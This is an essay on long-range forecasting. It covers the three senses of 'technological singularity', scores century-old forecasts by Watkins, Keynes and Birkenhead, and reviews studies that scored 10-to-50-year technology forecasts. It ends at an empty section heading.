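# Forecasting the world a century ahead, with and without a technological singularity

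## The question, the basic terms and the three meanings of "singularity"

Long-range forecasting is the attempt to state, with reasons, what the world will be like decades or centuries from now. A forecast made today for a century ahead concerns the world of about 2126. Most past forecasters assumed that people would still be in charge at the end of the period. Some researchers no longer assume this because they expect a technological singularity before then, meaning the creation of machines more intelligent than people, followed by rapid change. A few of them add that nobody alive now can usefully describe the post-singularity world, meaning civilisation after that change, whether or not people still direct it.

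One way to find out how much anyone can say about the world a century ahead is to write down, today, ten statements about 2126 that a reader in that year could mark true or false. Such statements are easy to think of, but they rest on very different kinds of support. Population trends bear on whether more than five billion people will be alive, and the record of past constitutions bears on whether the United States will still have its 1787 constitution. If present physics is right, no spacecraft will have outrun light. Whether people will live permanently on Mars depends a good deal on what somebody will be willing to pay for.

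### Forecasts, scenarios and calibration

A forecast is a statement about the future that is precise enough to check, ideally with a probability attached. Luke Muehlhauser, writing in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites a 1973 survey that asked researchers when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Their most common answer was "more than 50 years", which is imprecise because it would be right whether the machines took sixty years to arrive or six thousand.

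The wording of a survey question can also change the result. At a conference in 2006, 41 per cent of respondents said that computers would never simulate "every aspect of human intelligence". Muehlhauser suspects that some of them took the phrase to include consciousness, and that far fewer would have answered "never" to a question about machines replacing people in almost all jobs. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, also vary, so a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition applies.

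The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Forecasting is hard even over short horizons. In 1989 the chess programmer David Levy asked participants in the computer chess championship, who built the programs, when a program would beat the human world champion. This happened eight years later, in 1997. According to Muehlhauser, one person named the right year, thirteen guessed too early, twenty-eight guessed too late (eleven of them said 2010 or after) and one said never.

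A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, offered without a claim that it will happen. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, has about a 35 per cent chance of coming true. Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who have studied and trained forecasters, find scenarios useful when they come with "clear diagnostic signposts", events that would show whether the world is moving towards the scenario or away from it. A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if a named event happens first, so a later reader can score it only if that event occurs.

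Forecasters usually assign a probability to a statement by starting from a base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in comparable past cases. For the American constitution, one could count how many of the constitutions in force in 1926 are still in force, then adjust for how the American case differs.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often such events occur. If someone makes fifty forecasts at 70 per cent and fifty at 90 per cent, she is well calibrated if about 35 of the first group and 45 of the second come true, even though about twenty forecasts were wrong. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a weather forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning, although this doesn't help people decide which days to carry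 an umbrella.

Horowitz and Tetlock advise forecasters to state numbers so that they can get feedback on their accuracy and learn from it. Forecasters looking a hundred years ahead will die before they get that feedback. Anyone judging a forecast for 2126 must therefore look at how older forecasts turned out, or at how the same methods perform over shorter periods, and assume that the results apply to the new forecast. A structural break, which is a lasting change in the process behind a trend that makes the old trend misleading, would invalidate that assumption. A singularity would be a very large structural break.

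### How the word acquired its meanings

The word "singularity" entered this discussion from mathematics. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) mentions a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam does not record which of them chose the word, and the passage does not discuss intelligent machines.

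In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, so its behaviour nearby does not determine a value at that point. On the next page, Ulam describes von Neumann's own forecasting, which drew on an enormous knowledge of history, as a sort of analytic continuation, the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. By Ulam's account, this worked amazingly well for the politics leading to the Second World War and for the course of the war. It failed after 1945, when von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam wondered whether game theory had given von Neumann too rational a view of how events come about.

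In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast with a horizon of 35 years that failed. He also guessed that the first machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would devise for designing the later ones.

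Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to the arrival of the machines Good had described. He recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as the earliest use in print. In that column he called the coming transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a novelist, about the difficulty of writing about the period this report considers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author would need a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

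Ten years later, Vinge set out the idea at length in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event, whereas von Neumann, in Vinge's reading of Ulam, had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw four possible routes to it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks together with their users might "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers, or biology might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described a world in which it never comes. One sign of that world would be that hardware performance began to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further gains. He could not supply a base rate, since the best analogy he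 could find was the rise of humankind, which had happened only once.

Vinge chose the word "singularity" because, as he explained in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves the interview.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the term popular with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but gave it nearly the opposite meaning. His argument starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that progress is exponential because people use the more capable methods of one stage of technology to create the next. Success also attracts more money and effort, so the growth rate rises too. When one method runs out, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another replaces it and the overall curve continues. Kurzweil projects such curves forward to reach a date for the singularity, which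 the discussion site LessWrong gives as 2045.

### Three schools and the forecast for 2126

The word later took on more meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine, and the main ones fall into three groups. The others include a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already separated the three main groups in a short essay on the "schools" of singularity thought (Yudkowsky 2007), which gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

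The core claim of Kurzweil's school of accelerating change is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own lifetimes expect too little of it. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which an analyst can predict fairly precisely when a given capability will arrive. If the strong claim is true, forecasting 2126 is laborious but ordinary work. The analyst picks a quantity, fits a curve and reads off the value for that year, because the law of accelerating returns leaves no room for a structural break in the overall trend. The core claim alone gives no dates and only warns forecasters to expect more change than seems natural.

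The event horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds would differ in kind from most science fiction. Its strong claim, the unpredictability thesis, is that people today cannot usefully predict what follows the singularity, because they would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level. If the thesis holds, nobody can fill in the ten statements for a 2126 that comes after a singularity.

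Good's intelligence explosion is the third school. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology can improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is one half, the process dies out after two improvements in total, and if it is nine tenths, after ten. If the average is above one, the process can continue until it reaches a physical limit.

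The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divides the argument into steps that can be challenged separately. *The Singularity* argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Each step is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which are disasters, deliberate prevention or a lack of desire to continue. He distinguishes this argument from a speed explosion, in which machines design faster computers and then work faster themselves. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size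 so that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Good's argument does not depend on it.

Researchers now discuss the feedback by asking which parts of AI development machines can take over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought expects the software loop to be automated first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. The share of AI research that machines do is therefore a signpost that observers can track from year to year.

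An explosion, unlike a smooth curve, makes the forecast for 2126 hang on one event. For any statement X about that year, with S standing for a singularity before then,

P(X) = P(S) × P(X if S) + P(not S) × P(X if not S).

Let X be the statement that national governments still make the laws most people live under in 2126. Suppose, for illustration, that X has a 20 per cent chance of being true after a singularity and a 90 per cent chance without one. A forecaster who puts the chance of a singularity at 10 per cent should then give X 83 per cent, and one who puts it at 90 per cent should give X 27 per cent. Their forecasts can differ this much even if they agree on everything about politics.

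Two ideas about where an explosion might end offer some help in arriving at the 20 per cent. The first is technological maturity, the state in which nearly every important technology that is physically possible has been developed. Physics would limit the result, whatever route led to it. The second is lock-in, in which something such as a regime or a set of values has become very hard to change and so might last until 2126.

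Yudkowsky mainly argues that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of AI more intelligent than people. Nobody can make such a forecast on the strong event-horizon view, because it would require predicting what a smarter mind will do. The strong explosion view implies that progress would be much faster than the forecast predicts, because the designers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors.

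Even if the unpredictability thesis is true, some forecasting is possible as long as the singularity is uncertain. If nobody can say how likely X is after a singularity, that probability could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the equation gives a range instead of a single number. If the probability of a singularity is 10 per cent, the statement about national governments has a probability between 81 and 91 per cent, which is still a useful forecast. If the probability of a singularity is 90 per cent, the range is 9 to 99 per cent.

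## Hundred-year forecasts that have come due

A few century-ahead forecasts are now old enough to check. John Elfreth Watkins, an American civil engineer, left the most useful set because he made many short claims with a single deadline. In *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, published in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, Watkins (1900) said he had asked leading American scientists and scholars what would happen in their own fields before 2001. He did not name them. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can test how well calibrated the forecasts were.

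### Watkins's list, item by item

The number of predictions in the list varies by source. Rose (2007), in *The next (last) 100 Years*, gives 29. Playing in the World Game's blog post *Predictions from 1900* reprints the full list as 28 headed items, most of which contain several claims.

The table scores each of those 28 items on the claim in its heading, or in its first sentence if the heading is only a label. It compares the claim with American life at the start of 2001, unless the item concerns somewhere else. An item is a hit if the claim was true and most of the supporting detail was right. It is a partial hit if the claim was true but most of the detail was wrong, or if people had the promised thing by other means or to a lesser degree. Everything else is a miss, even if some of the details were right. A service that people already had in 1900 gets no credit.

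| Watkins's claim | Situation at the start of 2001 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 350 to 500 million Americans; Nicaragua and Mexico join the Union | 281 million; neither joined | Miss |
| Americans one to two inches taller, living 50 years, in suburbs | Taller by about that much; life expectancy 77; city houses remain | Partial |
| No C, X or Q in the alphabet | All three in use | Miss |
| Central plants pipe hot and cold air to houses | Heating and air conditioning, mostly made in each building | Partial |
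| Mosquitoes, flies and roaches almost gone | Still common | Miss |
| Bought cooked meals replace home cooking | Takeaway and ready meals common; most households still cook | Partial |
| Shops may not expose food to the air | Much packaging and refrigeration; open produce still legal | Partial |
| No coal for heating or cooking; water power instead | Few homes burn coal, but it generates about half of all electricity | Partial |
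| No streetcars; city traffic runs above or below ground | Most cities scrapped streetcars; traffic stays on the surface | Partial |
| Photographs telegraphed from any distance, in colour | Routine | Hit |
| Trains at 150 miles an hour; coast to coast in a day and a night | One line reaches 150 on short stretches; coast to coast takes about three days | Partial |
| Cars cheaper than horses, and replacing them | Cars replaced horses but cost more | Partial |
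| Everybody can walk ten miles | Most adults are overweight | Miss |
| New York to Liverpool in two days by electric ship | Ships take about a week; aeroplanes take hours | Partial |
| Airships cannot compete for passengers or freight | Airlines dominate long-distance travel | Miss |
| Aerial warships and forts on wheels | Bombers, tanks, submarines, aerial photography | Hit |
| No wild animals outside menageries; no rats | Plenty of both | Miss |
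| People watch distant events on screens, with sound | Live television | Hit |
| Wireless telephones span the world, without operators | Direct dialling and mobile phones | Hit |
| Grand opera telephoned to homes | Radio, television and recordings carry it | Partial |
| Free university; free meals and medical care for poor pupils | University subsidised; free school lunches common | Partial |
| Pneumatic tubes deliver shopping | Vans deliver it | Miss |
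| Electricity speeds up vegetables | Some lit greenhouses; no electrified soil | Partial |
| Oranges grow in Philadelphia | They arrive by refrigerated transport, which he also predicted | Partial |
| Strawberries as large as apples | No, though some other fruit is seedless | Miss |
| Peas as large as beets | No | Miss |
| Black, blue and green roses; any flower in any colour | No true black or blue rose | Miss |
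| Few drugs swallowed; doctors see through the body | Pills remain normal; scanners do show the living heart | Miss |

That makes 4 hits, 13 partial hits and 11 misses, a success rate of 14 per cent counting only full hits and 61 per cent including partial ones. A different scorer could reasonably move half a dozen items up or down a grade. The blogger, for example, credits Watkins with an accurate prediction in the last item because of medical scanning, but under a rule based on headings that item is a miss. A hit rate for an old list therefore means very little without the rule used to score it.

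Three of Watkins's four hits concern communication and the other concerns weapons, fields in which working prototypes or serious experiments existed by 1900. He noted that people were already telegraphing photographs over short distances. His worst results are in biology, where he expected breeders and boards of health to reshape or exterminate species almost at will. His two-day crossing to England is a partial hit only because he was wrong about aircraft in the next item.

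### Keynes on income and working hours

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high a hundred years later. He also expected people to share out whatever work remained, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. According to the Japan Times (2024), he wrote the essay for a lecture at a boys' school in 1928 and revised it for two years, through the stock market crash.

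A fourfold rise over a century requires growth of 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise requires 2.1 per cent. Keynes based these rates on recent growth rather than the long-run past. He thought that capital might grow by 2 per cent a year and that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent. Standard growth accounting, which gives capital about a third of the weight, turns those figures into roughly 1.7 per cent a year, or a fivefold rise in a century, if the amount of labour stays the same. Long-run growth had been slower. Keynes thought that living standards in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold since the modern age of invention began, or about 0.6 per cent a year counting from 1700.

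With four years to go, the forecast looks likely to come true. Historical national accounts put British output per head at between four and five times its 1930 level. American output per head is six to eight times as high, depending on the price series. Keynes concluded that the economic problem might be solved within the century, assuming "no important wars and no important increase in population". The Second World War began nine years later and the world's population has quadrupled since 1930, so a strict scorer would call that conclusion void, even though living standards rose about as much as he expected.

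Keynes's forecast was easier to get right because he did not have to name specific inventions, and because fast progress in one industry could offset slow progress in another. His range was also wide, with the top at twice the bottom. The forecast was still bold in 1930, because it required growth more than twice as fast as the average since 1700.

Keynes correctly predicted that working hours would fall, but he expected a fifteen-hour week. British workers put in roughly 48 hours a week in 1930 and now average about 32 including part-timers, or about 37 for full-timers. Hours have fallen by a third at most, while Keynes expected a cut of more than two thirds.

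Keynes's forecast went wrong partly in its arithmetic. To live four to eight times as well on 15 hours of work a week instead of 48, people would have to produce 13 to 26 times as much per hour, which means growth in hourly output of 2.6 to 3.3 per cent a year for a century. Keynes's own figures for capital and efficiency support either the higher living standard or a much shorter week at a more modest standard, but not the higher standard and the 15-hour week together.

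People could, on average, have chosen the shorter week. Output per hour has risen more than fourfold, so twelve hours of work now produce about as much as 48 did in 1930. Keynes expected people to stop near that point because he thought most would turn to other things once they had met their absolute needs, which a person feels whatever others have. He conceded that relative needs, which a person satisfies by rising above others, might have no limit. The nearest thing he had to a base rate was how the rich of his own day used their leisure. He found that most of them had "failed disastrously", but he set this aside and decided that everyone else would do better with practice.

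Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* gives a different explanation: working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This helps to explain why low-paid workers cannot afford to cut their hours, but not why the well-off did not cut theirs, as Keynes's theory of needs implies they would have. Keynes had much weaker evidence for his forecast of hours, which depended on what people would want, than for his forecast of income, which depended on what they would be able to produce.

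### Birkenhead's 2030, nearly due

The Earl of Birkenhead, a Conservative politician and former Lord Chancellor, also expected very short hours. In *The World in 2030 A.D.*, published the same year as Keynes's forecast, he predicted that cheap power would cut the working week to at most ten hours in all the world's workshops. Their agreement adds little support to either forecast, since both men were writing in Britain at the same time and reasoning from the same rise in productivity.

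Birkenhead's deadline of 2030 is a little over three years away, so any score is provisional. He was right that people would watch distant events live, in colour, from their own homes. He expected scientists to grow steak in laboratories from a "parent" piece of tissue, and companies now sell small amounts of cultivated meat, but agriculture is nowhere near the "decay" he predicted. In 1930 he called the abolition of epidemic disease by 2030 "fairly certain", but the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020. He also expected injections to restore youth, which they do not, and children to develop outside the mother's body. No child has yet done so from fertilisation to birth, although in vitro fertilisation has been routine for decades.

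Atomic energy was Birkenhead's most striking success, but it also shows how hard it is to predict dates. He wrote that the person who would learn to release it was "at present in his cradle or unborn". Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who discovered and explained nuclear fission in 1938 and 1939, were all adults when he wrote. The discovery came far sooner than he expected, but the limitless cheap power he thought would follow has not arrived, and coal mining, which he expected atomic energy to end, continues on an enormous scale.

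He predicted military technology well but misjudged how countries would use it. He described commanders using wireless to direct columns of fast tanks, which aircraft would supply and protect, and much of this happened in 1940. But he doubted that any country would destroy an enemy's industrial cities from the air, because economies had become so interdependent that the attacker would ruin itself too. He knew that people had used the same argument before 1914 to rule out a general European war. German bombers attacked London ten years after he published the book.

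### Writing before industrialisation

Watkins, Keynes and Birkenhead all wrote after industrial growth and organised research had begun, and both trends continued through the period they were forecasting. Birkenhead openly assumed that the rate of scientific progress would stay roughly constant. Their successes are therefore little evidence of how well people can forecast across a structural break. Two older books offer a rough test of that.

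In 1733, the Irish clergyman Samuel Madden published a book of imaginary letters from British envoys to their prime minister in 1997 and 1998. According to the page-by-page summary in the University of Oldenburg's *Samuel Madden, Memoirs of the Twentieth Century (1733)*, news in Madden's 1990s still travels by ship and horse-drawn carriage, and a letter from Moscow takes three weeks to a month to reach London. The Royal Printing House still sets type by hand. Doctors have somewhat better medicines but no new techniques, and there are no new hospitals. The large changes are religious and political. The Jesuits have won over the Russian court, and the European powers must bring their quarrels to London before they can lawfully go to war.

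Madden included some inventions, such as accurate weather instruments at Oxford and telescopes that show cities on the Moon. But in the Oldenburg summary, his improvements come from separate schemes that somebody funds or rewards with prizes, and one discovery does not lead to the next. He seems to have lacked the idea of cumulative technical progress. The book is a satire on the Jesuits, so their triumph may not be a sincere forecast, but the satire gave him no reason to keep the horses. He also put a George VI on the British throne, and a king of that name did reign from 1936 to 1952, though a correct forecast like this can be luck.

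The hero of Louis-Sébastien Mercier's novel *The Year 2440* (1771) falls asleep in Paris and wakes almost seven centuries later. In Mercier's 2440, slavery, standing armies, monks and arbitrary arrest are gone, hospitals have been reformed, and the royal library has shrunk to a single room of worthwhile books. Trousson (1982), in *Du millénarisme à la théorie du progrès*, places the novel between Turgot and Condorcet, two early theorists of progress. For Mercier, though, progress meant better laws and morals. France still has a king, women still devote themselves to the home, and people still travel on foot or by carriage. The reforms come peacefully in the novel, but the French Revolution began eighteen years after the book appeared.

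The steam engine, the machine that did most to make both books obsolete, was already in use. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines when Madden wrote, and James Watt patented his improved engine two years before Mercier published.

Keynes judged that in the four thousand years up to 1700, the best periods were at most twice as prosperous as the others. A careful forecaster in 1700 who took this as the base rate would have said that living standards in 1930 would almost certainly be no more than double those of 1700. By Keynes's estimate they were about four times as high, so the forecaster would have been wrong despite properly using the longest possible run of data.

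A satire, a utopia and one hypothetical forecaster are weak evidence. People writing about 2126 also have an advantage over Madden because they have at least identified the break that might come, but that is not enough to predict what life will be like after it.

### Four types of error

Watkins's most common error is to predict the right function but the wrong device. He predicted that houses would get warm air in winter and cool air in summer from spigots, and houses are now heated and cooled, but by other means. This error does little harm, because a reader in 1900 who planned for comfortable houses and live opera at home would have planned well. It suggests that forecasters should say what people will be able to do and leave out the equipment. But they can't assume that people will get whatever they want, since people in 1900 wanted to be rid of mosquitoes as much as they wanted music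 at home, and mosquitoes are still common.

Forecasters also tend to predict larger versions of what already exists. Pneumatic tubes carried mail in some cities in 1900, so Watkins expected them to reach every home. He also predicted larger peas and strawberries. Forecasters make this mistake partly because such predictions are sometimes correct. Birkenhead observed that the locomotives of 1930 differed from those of the 1860s only in size and power. Someone who predicted bigger steam engines in 1870 would have been right for sixty years, until diesel and electric engines replaced them.

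Forecasters also assume that society will stay the same while machines change. Watkins imagined a husband in the middle of the Atlantic telephoning his wife in her boudoir in Chicago. The French postcards of the year 2000 show the same assumption. According to Armbrecht's *How good are we at predicting the future?*, Jean-Marc Côté and other artists made these images between 1899 and 1910, and 87 survive. In one of the best known, a schoolmaster feeds books into a grinder that sends their contents by wire into his pupils' heads. One boy turns the handle, and the pupils still sit in rows at wooden desks.

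Birkenhead made the error about his own profession. He thought law and politics, the two subjects on which he claimed some authority, were the least likely to change much, although his preface lists women's entry into Parliament, the law and medicine among the surprises of the previous century. A University of Bristol blog post notes that his chapter on women predicts birth outside the body while taking a firmly traditional view of women's place.

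Expecting more social change would not always have improved these forecasts. Keynes expected people to give up the love of money and most of their working hours, and they did neither. Birkenhead thought that electors might vote directly on every vital issue within twenty minutes of the last speech. The technology for this has existed for years, but voters still elect representatives. Both men overestimated how far habits and institutions would adapt to new wealth or machines, whereas Birkenhead and Watkins underestimated how far women would change their own position. The texts contain no rule for predicting which customs will last.

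The most serious error is to leave out a major development. Watkins's 28 items include no computers, nuclear weapons, antibiotics or space flight. Item-by-item scoring cannot detect such omissions, because it tests only what the forecaster mentioned. Someone could make ten correct statements about 2126 and still give a badly misleading picture of that year. Madden and Mercier are the extreme cases. Their largest omission was industrialisation, which changed almost everything they described.

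### Survivorship

Most hundred-year forecasts disappear, and the ones people still read, including all of these, are not a random sample of those made. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Predictor Who Got It Right (Mostly)* says that most forecasts "are promptly forgotten" but that Watkins "deserves to be remembered". The magazine picked him because he seemed to have done well.

Suppose that a thousand people each publish ten forecasts, and that every forecast has a 30 per cent chance of coming true, independently of the rest. About eleven of them will get seven or more right by chance. If later editors reprint only those eleven lists, readers will conclude that some people in the past could see a century ahead.

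The filter can also make old forecasters look worse than they were, as when editors reprint the French postcards because their errors are funny. Other texts survive for reasons unrelated to accuracy. People read Keynes's essay because Keynes wrote it. Madden's book almost disappeared. A note of 1782, reprinted in Madden and Gillick's *Memoirs of the Twentieth Century* (2010), reports that 890 of the 1,000 copies went back to the author within a fortnight and that he probably destroyed them.

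For this reason the texts can show what kinds of mistakes forecasters make over a century, but not how often such forecasts succeed. To estimate that rate, someone would have to collect forecasts by a fixed rule, without looking at the outcomes. Researchers have come closer to this standard with collections of forecasts by twentieth-century futurists, but those forecasts cover decades rather than a century.

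## Scoring technology forecasts over 10 to 50 years

Researchers have tried to avoid the survivorship problem by collecting many technology forecasts under a fixed rule and scoring all of them. Most of the forecasts are for 10 to 50 years ahead. Scorers extract individual statements from old documents, decide what counts as success, ask judges to apply that criterion and average their verdicts. Published scores range from under 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in how scorers carried out these steps.

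A forecaster's score can depend on how the text is divided into statements. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers who scored his predictions for Armstrong (2013), *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, treated these as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives a score of 50 per cent. If the two had been treated as a single prediction, Kurzweil would have scored zero, because part of it was marked false.

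The criterion for success matters just as much. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives the example of a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong about 2000, but a scorer who allows an error of about five years on a 28-year horizon would call it a success.

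### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright scored the list with a panel of eight experts from industry and universities. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method and re-examines the result.

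Each expert rated the forecasts from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 ("Not Yet") something that might still happen. Ratings of 4 and 5 were for forecasts that were wrong or that baffled the judge. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

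Under this rule, a forecast fails if seven judges say "Okay" and the eighth says "Not Yet", because the average is 2.125. It passes only if one of the seven thinks it remarkable enough for a "Bingo", so the score depends partly on how surprising a forecast was, not just on whether it came true. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ratings of this kind is technically improper, but he doubts that a better statistic would change the overall picture much.

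Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but fewer than half in the other fields, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, and widespread use of computers in business. Among the worst were human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright thought forecasters did better in computing and communication because the equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

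Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They may not have meant this as a probability, because they also said that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list of 25 innovations, which they called less likely and described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". This implies a chance of between 17 and 83 per cent for each of the 25, so they must have given the items on the main list more than 83 per cent. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident. On this reading, giving every item on the main list roughly even odds would have been well calibrated overall.

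### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, looked for publications from 1990 to 2000 that described the technology of warfare in 2020. They dropped those that were vague about the date or the technology and kept five sources, among them a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and anything purely naval or airborne. They also removed caveats, so if a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they recorded a claim that it would be. The result was a list of 81 statements.

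Kott and Perconti counted a statement as true if, by 2020, some technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, a company offered it for sale, or somebody was using it, even experimentally. They did not require wide use, because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment in quantity. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements they felt able to judge on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

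The average mark was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 66 of the 81 statements (81 per cent) were at least half true, and 59 (73 per cent) were more than half true. Their highest figure, 89 per cent, is the share of statements that pointed to a field in which research had made significant progress and was still active. That share can include forecasts of weapons that nobody has managed to build.

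As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technologies did best. The 38 statements about them averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The average was 0.95 for sensors and 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare, but 0.50 for weapons that fire at visible targets.

The weapons category, however, could hardly have scored above 0.78, because two pairs of its nine statements contradicted each other and at most one statement in each pair could be fully right. One source said that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected a combat aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft. Sources disagreed in a similar way about electromagnetic guns. Other statements needed very little foresight, such as the predictions that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that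 satellites and aircraft like JSTARS, a radar plane that had already flown in the Gulf War of 1991, would track enemy forces.

Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the gap between information and physical technologies are far from obvious. If Albright's explanation is right, their study does not independently confirm that information technology is easy to forecast. Both sets of forecasts cover decades in which computer chips improved at a fairly steady rate, so the two results may both reflect the same long trend. Any field with a steady trend would then be easier to forecast, but only while the trend lasted.

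### Timing and existence

A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues seems to show the opposite. According to Kott and Perconti, it found that 38 to 39 per cent of technology forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those with horizons of 11 years or more. Each forecast named the year of an event, and it counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year.

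Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a device would appear in 2010. The horizon is 20 years, so the test used by Fye and colleagues allows six years either way, from 2004 to 2016. If the device appeared in 1998, the forecast fails their test but passes a test like Kott and Perconti's, which requires only that the device existed by 2010. If the device appeared in 2014, the forecast passes the first test and fails the second.

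The same set of forecasts could therefore score 14 per cent on timing and 76 per cent on whether the technologies existed by the stated date. For example, of 100 technologies forecast to arrive in 20 years, 68 might arrive before year 14, eight between years 14 and 20, six between years 20 and 26, and 18 later or never. The forecasts for the eight and the six would be right on timing, and the 68 and the eight would exist by year 20.

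These invented numbers show that the two results are compatible, but they probably don't describe what happened. They require most technologies to arrive much earlier than forecast, whereas *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, suggests that futurists more often expect things too soon. The choice of statements probably also explains part of the gap, because many of the military forecasts described systems that armies were already working on or would obviously want.

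The fall to 14 per cent is worse than it looks, because the test allows a larger error for longer forecasts, from a year and a half at five years to six years at 20. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their result doesn't directly measure accuracy over longer horizons.

Some studies still conflict after their criteria are made clear. William Halal's TechCast project forecasts the year in which 30 per cent of potential users in industrial countries will have adopted a technology. Kott and Perconti cite its finding that forecasts made ten years ahead had an average error of about three years in one direction and one year in the other. Errors of that size would pass the test used by Fye and colleagues, yet most of the forecasts in their study failed it. The two projects used different forecasts and different definitions of arrival, and we cannot tell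 from the published figures which difference matters more.

A forecast for 2126 needs accurate timing only if it depends on the order of events, such as which of two technologies comes first. Someone who predicts commercial fusion power by then does not need to know whether it will arrive in 2045 or 2110. The post on futurists' records makes a similar distinction. Its author's impression is that futurists have judged fairly well what would be technically possible, but have shown little ability to predict when it would come, how it would change society or which inventions people would buy.

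### The dispute over Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

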